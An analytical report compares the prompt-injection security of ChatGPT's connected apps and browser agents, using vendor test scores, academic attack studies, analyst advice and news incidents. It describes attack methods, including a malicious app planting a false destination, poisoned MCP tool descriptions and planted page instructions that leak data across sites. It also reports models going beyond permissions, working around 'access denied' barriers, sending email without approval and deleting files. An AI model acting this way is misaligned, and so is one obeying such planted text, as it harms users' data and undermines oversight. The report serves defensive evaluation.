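OpenAI instead tested Astra with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. Some of this improvement may come from training against GPT-Red's particular style.

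Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in automated red-teaming, tried 1,810 attacks from its own collection. It estimated that an attacker with up to 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With an independent 0.21% chance of success on each attempt, the figure for Astra would have been about 3%. The two sets of attacks differ, but the results show that a model can score very highly on single attempts and still face a noticeable risk from a persistent attacker.

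Gray Swan's attacks covered tool use, computer use and coding. The 8.5% figure combines all three, so it doesn't show whether apps or browser agents are safer.

The Astra card also includes a test in which users make harmful requests in conversations with plugins connected. OpenAI reports that Astra handles these agentic requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. This tests the app route directly, but with users who want to do harm rather than attackers who mislead ChatGPT.

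### What a model score shows about an app

A prompt injection test usually measures whether the model follows the attacker's instructions. If it does, the outcome depends on the app and its settings. Suppose a malicious email tells ChatGPT to forward a contract to a stranger, and the model tries to do so. The table lists the controls that could still stop the contract from being sent, based on OpenAI's descriptions of them.

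| Setup | What could still stop the email |
|---|---|
| The administrator has turned off sending | ChatGPT has no tool for sending it |
| The administrator allows only the company's domain | ChatGPT can't send to the stranger's address |
| The user has chosen "Always ask" | The user, if they notice the address on the card |
| The user has kept "Allow low-risk actions" | The classifier, or the user if ChatGPT shows a card |
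| A custom server has labelled its sending tool read-only | OpenAI's other checks, if they detect the problem |

The model's score would be the same in all five rows. In the first two, the product would be safer than one would expect from the score. In the last, the model's resistance might be the only protection that works.

Real apps may also be harder for the model to use safely than the ones in a test. A custom server can have vague tool descriptions, and users can combine it with servers that OpenAI has never tested alongside it. TechRepublic recommends testing connectors, uploads and browsing tools as well as the model.

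On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began using GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chats on its main paid plans and announced GPT-6 Luna for the free and Go plans. A Plus subscriber who asks for help with email in an ordinary chat may therefore not be using Astra, the model whose scores are best known.

In one test in the Astra card, an agent working on a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action 11% of the time, while Astra and Luna never did. The test used a browser, so the exact rate may not apply to email, but it shows that Astra's results can't be assumed to hold for Sol.

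Approval rules also vary outside ordinary chats. The builder of a Workspace Agent, an agent that an organisation sets up for its members, decides which app actions the agent may take and when it asks for approval. Codex has its own controls, which ChatGPT's settings for custom servers don't directly govern.

The browser agents' confirmation scores don't fill this gap, because they measure whether the model asks for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers this in the section "User Confirmations During Computer Use". For GPT-5.6 Sol, Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026) lists scores of 0.98 for financial confirmations, 0.99 for other high-risk confirmations and 0.93 for general ones, but marks its figures as unverified.

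In an app, both the model and a classifier affect whether the user is asked for confirmation, so a model could score perfectly on confirmations in a browser and a harmful edit could still get past the app classifier.

### Tests of dots with malicious email

The tests of dots come much closer to a test of the app route, because OpenAI looked specifically at attacks that arrive through email and other connected content. OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the Astra card on 29 September 2026, the day it launched them.

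In the first test, OpenAI gave each dot 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. Some were designed to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or redirect a payment. GPT-Red had information about the dot's confirmation policy and tools that most real attackers would have to guess. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks across 100 runs and 16,600 malicious emails.

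A third of the emails in that inbox were malicious, which might have made the dots more cautious. The second test avoided this problem. GPT-Red refined a single email over repeated attempts, using the dot's responses, and the dot started each attempt without having seen the earlier attack emails. GPT-Red ran 100 such sequences, totaling 2,638 valid attempts, and again none succeeded.

These are strong results, but they don't show that the risk is zero. If 3% of such sequences succeeded, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 100. All the attacks also came from GPT-Red, and a person might try something different.

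Internal and external testers tried other approaches, including impersonating colleagues and posing as online marketplaces. They tested email, calendar, shopping and business tasks in realistic workspaces with invented data. The dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and every attempt to add an outsider to an internal meeting failed.

The testers found weaknesses in how the dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policies and found that the changes worked in the scenarios it retested. It was still working on known vulnerabilities at launch, but considered the release appropriate because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

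OpenAI also tested for mistakes that happen without an attacker. In one evaluation, it gave a dot a series of related tasks with different limits, often without saying that the limits had changed. The dots went moderately beyond what they were allowed to do in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. These violations included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document. OpenAI found no severe cases, but a dot is meant to keep working for much longer than ten tasks.

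In another evaluation, OpenAI changed a dot's permissions or the scope of its task partway through. The dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which OpenAI explicitly changed a permission.

OpenAI also tested the automatic reviewer that can block a dot's actions. It altered records of employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, with 30 examples in each of six categories. The reviewer generally performed well but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear what the user had authorised. This test is more relevant to app approvals than a browser confirmation score, because it measures whether a system outside the model can recognise an unauthorised action. OpenAI doesn't say in the appendix whether the same reviewer decides when ChatGPT shows an approval card for an ordinary app.

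### The two records compared

The table compares what OpenAI tested and published for apps and for browser agents. It lists Dots under apps because OpenAI tested them with connected email, although they also have a browser.

| Criterion | Browser agents | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety document | Operator card, January 2025; ChatGPT agent card, July 2025 | App security whitepaper, June 2026, without test scores; dots appendix, September 2026 |
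| Resistance to attacks | Operator susceptible in 23% of scenarios; ChatGPT agent resisted 67% to 99.5%, depending on the test | GPT-5.6 connector scores of 0.999 to 1.000, reported by NeuralTrust; no successes in the automated email tests of dots |
| Outside red-teaming | Testers from 20 countries for Operator; several cybersecurity organisations for ChatGPT agent | External testers for dots, September 2026; help article mentions red-teaming of write actions without naming testers |
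| Limits at launch | Small preview and watch mode for Operator; no memory and a restricted terminal for ChatGPT agent | Developer mode as a beta for Plus and Pro, September 2025; first Google and Microsoft writes off by default for organisations, March 2026 |
| User warnings | Watch mode notices; chief executive's warnings, July 2025 | "Dangerous" label on developer mode, September 2025; a risk warning for each custom server, by October 2026 |
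| Later security reports | GPT-5.5 card, April 2026, with a section on confirmations | OpenAI's post on a 2025 attack through email |

By these criteria, OpenAI published more about the safety of its browser agents at launch than about the safety of apps. It did warn users about apps, and its language about developer mode was blunter than anything in the Operator card. The main difference is that someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT agent in July 2025 could look up how often it failed to protect data in OpenAI's tests. In its warning about developer mode that September, OpenAI told users to expect attacks but didn't say how often they would succeed.

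The dots appendix brought app testing closer to the earlier standard and covered far more attacks than the Operator card. But it came out more than six months after OpenAI began adding write actions to its Google and Microsoft apps, and it covers a product with its own confirmation policy and automatic reviewer. An ordinary chat with Gmail connected has neither in the same form.

### One agent with both routes

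By late 2026, users often had both apps and a browser agent available. ChatGPT Work can use connected apps or operate a browser in the same task, and a dot has its own cloud browser alongside its connected tools. Some controls, such as Lockdown Mode, still apply differently to apps and browser agents.

OpenAI's newer tests reflect this overlap. In one set, originally designed for ChatGPT Work, the model uses realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions are complicated, but each task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy on when the model should ask for confirmation. The policy is on by default for users.

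The table shows how often the model did something it shouldn't have.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

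The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, particularly with transactions. It helped Astra less, which was already more careful, and didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, possibly because a leak is harder than a purchase to recognise as something that needs approval. A leak can look like an ordinary part of the task, such as adding background to a message.

These tasks used a computer or browser, so they don't measure how well an app's own approval card works. But they cover many jobs that people also give to apps, and an agent with both kinds of access can switch between the two.

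A control that applies to only one route may therefore fail to block an action. Suppose an administrator has turned off sending in the Gmail app, but an employee has signed in to Gmail in the agent's browser. The agent can't call `send_email`, but it may be able to open Gmail and press Send. The administrator would need to restrict the browser as well, or rely on the model not to look for another way to send the email.

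OpenAI tested that kind of restraint by placing models in simulated workplaces just after they had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the product's other safeguards, many of which might have stopped these attempts.

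## How outsiders examined apps and browser agents

Academics, security firms, journalists and public authorities have all examined both apps and browser agents. Zenity, Radware and EdisonWatch attacked ChatGPT's connectors in 2025, and the browser company Brave attacked Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. By mid-2026 academics had tested ChatGPT's apps and its Atlas browser.

It is hard to say whether apps or browser agents got more attention, because much of the research on MCP concerns software other than ChatGPT, and much of the research on browser agents concerns other companies' browsers. The studies below are a selection, so their number doesn't show how closely each was examined. They are more useful for comparing what researchers tested and what went wrong.

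### Four studies of attacks

Two of these studies tested ChatGPT. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) examined whether one ChatGPT app could misdirect another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Atlas and four other browser agents leaked data from one website to another. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) tested other software that uses MCP.

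| Study | Software tested | Models | Size | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confused ChatGPT* | ChatGPT with two apps | Six, from o3 to GPT-5.5 | Several chats per model and attack | Worked on all six models; no rates given |
| *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* | ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 150 runs | 66% |
| *MCPTox* | The researchers' own MCP set-up | 20 model settings | 1,348 test cases | 36.5% on average, 72.8% at most |
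| *Breaking the Protocol* | Test agents using MCP | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B | 847 scenarios | 52.8% |

The number of scenarios in the last row comes from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the same experiment. Each study used its own attacks and definition of success, so the percentages don't show which route is safer.

### One ChatGPT app misdirecting another

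Wang, Jha and Lin built a malicious app that found tourist attractions and a harmless one that found hotels, then connected both to ChatGPT. The attack worked only if the user had connected the malicious app and used it in the same conversation as the hotel app.

An app's interface can send the model a message, for example to ask for a summary of results. Of the 888 apps in OpenAI's directory in May 2026, 75 used this function. The malicious app used it to claim that the user wanted to visit Osaka, although they had asked about Tokyo. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT searched in Osaka. In a second version of the attack, ChatGPT called the hotel app even though the user hadn't asked for hotels.

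Both versions worked on all six models, though one model needed different wording. Without success rates, it is unclear how reliably they worked. GPT-5.5 resisted similar instructions when they arrived as data in a tool's result, so its resistance depended on how it received them.

The researchers also found two undocumented settings that strengthened the attack. One gave an app's message the same priority as OpenAI's own instructions, and the other hid the message from the user. None of the published apps whose code they could analyse used either setting. In its June whitepaper, OpenAI said it treats hidden messages from an app's interface as untrusted. The first setting would contradict that, unless OpenAI had closed it after the researchers last checked in May.

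Wang, Jha and Lin reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March. They say OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treated prompt injection findings as a matter of model behaviour. That gives outsiders less reason to look for attacks between apps. Such attacks may be a platform problem even when they work by fooling the model.

The test has two important limits. The researchers never published their malicious app, so it didn't have to pass OpenAI's review, and the hotel app could only search. They argue that the same method could confirm a booking or send a message, but they didn't demonstrate this, and an approval card might have stopped the action. ChatGPT would not normally show a card for the Osaka search, because its default setting lets it read without asking. The user could first catch the error when the results showed hotels in the wrong city.

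### Attacks through tool descriptions and other servers

*MCPTox* tests attacks hidden in a tool's description. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each test, they added a malicious tool to a server's list and gave the model an ordinary request. The malicious tool's description was designed to make the model misuse a legitimate tool, for instance by changing the recipient of an email. The attack could work even if the model never called the malicious tool.

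These attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the malicious description.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the harmful call. ChatGPT might still have blocked such a call or asked the user about it, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. But Wang, Jha and Lin confirmed that in 2026, text in a tool's description could still influence GPT-5.5 inside ChatGPT.

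*Breaking the Protocol* compares attacks on agents connected to tools through MCP with attacks on agents connected in other ways. The difference was largest for attacks that had to spread from one server to another, which succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. The study attributes this difference to MCP's lack of isolation between servers. The three models tested were old by the time the study appeared, so current models may well do better, and the gap between the two set-ups is more informative than either rate.

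### Private data carried between websites

Ordinary web browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading data that belongs to another. A browser agent can get around this rule during normal use by reading private information on one site, keeping it in context, and typing it into a form on another site.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this with imitation websites. The user first gave the agent a task involving private information, such as one in their email or bank account. The user then gave it a harmless task on a second site, where an attacker had planted instructions to reveal that information.

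The study's results for Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms pages, but only 12 of 30 on GitHub pages. Comet leaked about as often, in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers counted a leak only if the data exactly matched what the attacker wanted, so the figures exclude partial leaks. They tested Atlas and Comet only with handwritten attacks, which were generally less effective than automatically refined ones against the open-source agents.

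In OpenAI's own 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent, attacks that tried to leak data through the browser succeeded 22% to 33% of the time. In the outside test, Atlas with a newer model leaked data in 66% of runs. The difference shows why a company's own scores need outside checks, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT got worse, because the products and attacks differ.

The researchers also built a defence. It labels each piece of data with the website it came from and asks the user before the agent writes that data on another site. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, the defence eliminated the leaks in their benchmark and slowed tasks by about 2% to 6%. In everyday use, it would also depend on people reading the warnings, which many of Anthropic's testers failed to do when using its coding agent.

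Other research has also found browser agents vulnerable to attack. *WAInjectBench* (2025) lists earlier attacks whose highest success rates were 67%, 70% and 99.9%. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers who adapted what a page displayed compromised agents more than 90% of the time on average. Pages that compromised one agent also worked on others.

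### What Gartner and the UK's cyber agency advised

In December 2025 the analyst firm Gartner gave its strictest possible advice on AI browsers. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes it as telling security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner wanted the block to last until companies could manage the risks, which included:

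- prompt injection;
- wrong actions caused by poor reasoning;
- stolen credentials, if the agent visits a phishing site;
- expensive mistaken purchases;
- employees having the browser complete their security training for them.

The first two items on Gartner's list also apply to ChatGPT's apps, and so does the fourth if an app can buy things. Apps protect better than browser agents against stolen credentials, because with OAuth ChatGPT never has the user's password to type into a fake page. Most of the list, though, is a reason to check both apps and browser agents.

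The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed the underlying problem in a post the same month. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between a developer's instructions and untrusted content. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* dates the post to 8 December.

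TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC urged developers to treat models as "confusable deputies", systems that an attacker can trick into misusing their authority, and to limit the damage a compromised model can do. A company using ChatGPT's Gmail app could limit the damage by turning off sending or restricting it to approved domains. Users of a browser agent could sign it out of sensitive accounts.

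The NCSC had first warned about something close to the app route. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* describes that warning, which was about integrating models such as ChatGPT into other services. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) dates it to two years before the December post, around the time of the 2023 plugins.

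A PCMag article reposted in APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'* says Gartner and a UK government agency flagged AI browsers as potential threats. If that agency was the NCSC, the article made its warning sound too narrow, because the warning covered any application that gives untrusted text to a language model, including an assistant connected to a user's email.

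Gartner's advice on browsers was stricter than the NCSC's advice on either apps or browser agents. But two pieces of advice aren't enough to show how authorities and analysts in general compared apps with browser agents.

### Accidents that reached the news

Three searches of news indexes found one unconfirmed claim, and no confirmed case, of ChatGPT wrongly changing or sending something through an app. There was no separate search for browser accidents, so the results can't show whether apps or browser agents cause more accidents. Small errors, such as a misplaced meeting or a badly worded email, would also rarely make the news.

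On 20 September 2026, an X user shared screenshots in which a Reddit user said that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account without asking. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reports that the post had more than 8.2 million views and that there was no independent evidence that the email existed.

Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* describes screenshots in which ChatGPT said it had searched the account for FBI contacts, written the email and received a "SENT" confirmation from Gmail. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and the original Reddit post is gone.

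One commenter wrongly dismissed the story on the grounds that ChatGPT can only chat. By then, it had been able to send Gmail messages for three months. Still, ChatGPT's confession isn't good evidence, because a model can describe an action that never happened. The user's sent-mail folder would be much better evidence. It would also help to know what the user had asked for and which approval setting they had chosen.

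Better-documented accidents have happened outside ChatGPT's apps. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The model had full access and no sandbox, and it wiped the user's home directory while trying to change the location of a temporary folder. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and promised further safeguards.

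An accident with a different product, the autonomous agent OpenClaw, is closer to what could happen in a connected mailbox. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had told the agent to suggest which emails to delete and do nothing until she agreed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. Yue believed the agent lost her instruction when it had to compress its context because the inbox was so large. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

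An approval step in the software wouldn't have depended on the agent's memory, so her experience is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT's own approvals fail.

The other well-known cases are demonstrations, including AgentFlayer, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and Miyamura's calendar invitation, which all targeted ChatGPT's connectors. For browsers, *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recounts how Brave got Comet to fetch one-time passwords from email when a user asked it to summarise a page. Mezha's *OpenAI усунула вразливість ChatGPT, яка могла відкрити доступ до Gmail-акаунтів користувачів*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used the ShadowLeak flaw in a real attack. That is more reassuring than Radware's account, which doesn't address the question, but OpenAI was judging its own product and the report doesn't describe how OpenAI checked.

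### Whether apps need less scrutiny

Apps have advantages over browser agents, but they justify lighter scrutiny only when someone has used them to limit what ChatGPT can do. A company that lets ChatGPT only search calendars has less to check than one whose employees use a signed-in browser agent. That reasoning doesn't apply to a personal account connected to Gmail, several other apps and a custom server.

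**Typed inputs** make an app's actions easier to check, because software can read an email's recipient from a named field. But a valid input can still be wrong, such as an attacker's email address or Osaka as the destination instead of Tokyo. The fields help only if someone adds a rule about their contents, such as OpenAI's option to limit sending to approved domains. The hardened servers in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) use similar measures, including lists of allowed values and checks on sensitive inputs.

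Scopes limit apps less than the name suggests. ChatGPT's single Gmail scope covers both reading and sending. The Apple Messages plugin requires Full Disk Access, along with permission to use contacts and automation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT отримав доступ до приватних чатів на Mac*. Full Disk Access covers far more of a Mac than its messages. Apps still have an advantage over a signed-in browser session, which can give even broader access because it may let the agent change account settings. That advantage doesn't justify less scrutiny of an app that can both read and send private messages.

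Logs help most after something has gone wrong. An Enterprise customer could probably settle a claim like the FBI one quickly by checking its log of app calls. Personal users don't have an administrator's log, but they can check the service itself. Logging can't undo a sent email, so it is a poor reason to test less beforehand.

The best argument for treating apps more lightly than browser agents is that their tools can be turned off. If an app gives ChatGPT no tool for deleting files, a successful attack on the model can't delete files through that app. Turning tools off also fits the NCSC's advice to limit the damage from an attack. The protection covers only tools that someone has turned off, and it disappears if the same agent can do the job in a browser.

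The first argument for examining apps more closely than browser agents is that users don't watch what apps do. An app can change a calendar without opening it on the screen, and an event-triggered task can read email while the user is asleep. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI warns Messages users against lasting approval because it removes their final chance to check a text before ChatGPT sends it. But browser agents can also work in the background, as dots do on their cloud computers. The argument was stronger when Operator stopped working if the user looked away from a sensitive page.

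**Unreviewed servers** are a more specific problem. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites registries that list more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP servers, though this doesn't show how many are dangerous or how many ChatGPT users connect to them. Browser agents also read pages that nobody has reviewed, but a connected server keeps supplying tools, and its operator can later make a harmless tool malicious, which *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) calls a "rug pull". It recommends running tools with minimal permissions and, in critical environments, allowing only connectors from an internal approved list. Companies can do this in ChatGPT, while personal users have to judge each server themselves.

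Combining apps is the best-supported reason for concern. Wang, Jha and Lin showed that one app could change how ChatGPT used another, and *Breaking the Protocol* found its largest increase in successful attacks among those that crossed between servers. Reviewing each app separately can't rule this out, because both apps may work as described until a user connects them. Atlas had much the same problem when it carried data between websites, so the evidence supports testing combinations of websites as well as apps.

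Wang, Jha and Lin recommend giving each app a separate context, with a mediator that checks what passes between them. They acknowledge that the mediator would probably be a language model too, and that an attacker might fool it. As a simpler measure, they suggest that ChatGPT ask for confirmation when content from one app leads to a call to another. That would catch some attacks but also interrupt many ordinary requests.

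Users can reduce the risk by keeping fewer apps connected. Starting a new conversation removes text from an earlier app, but ChatGPT may still use both apps in the new conversation, because it can call any connected app that seems relevant, even if the user hasn't selected it. Someone who wants to keep an untrusted app away from their email would need to disconnect either that app or their email app.
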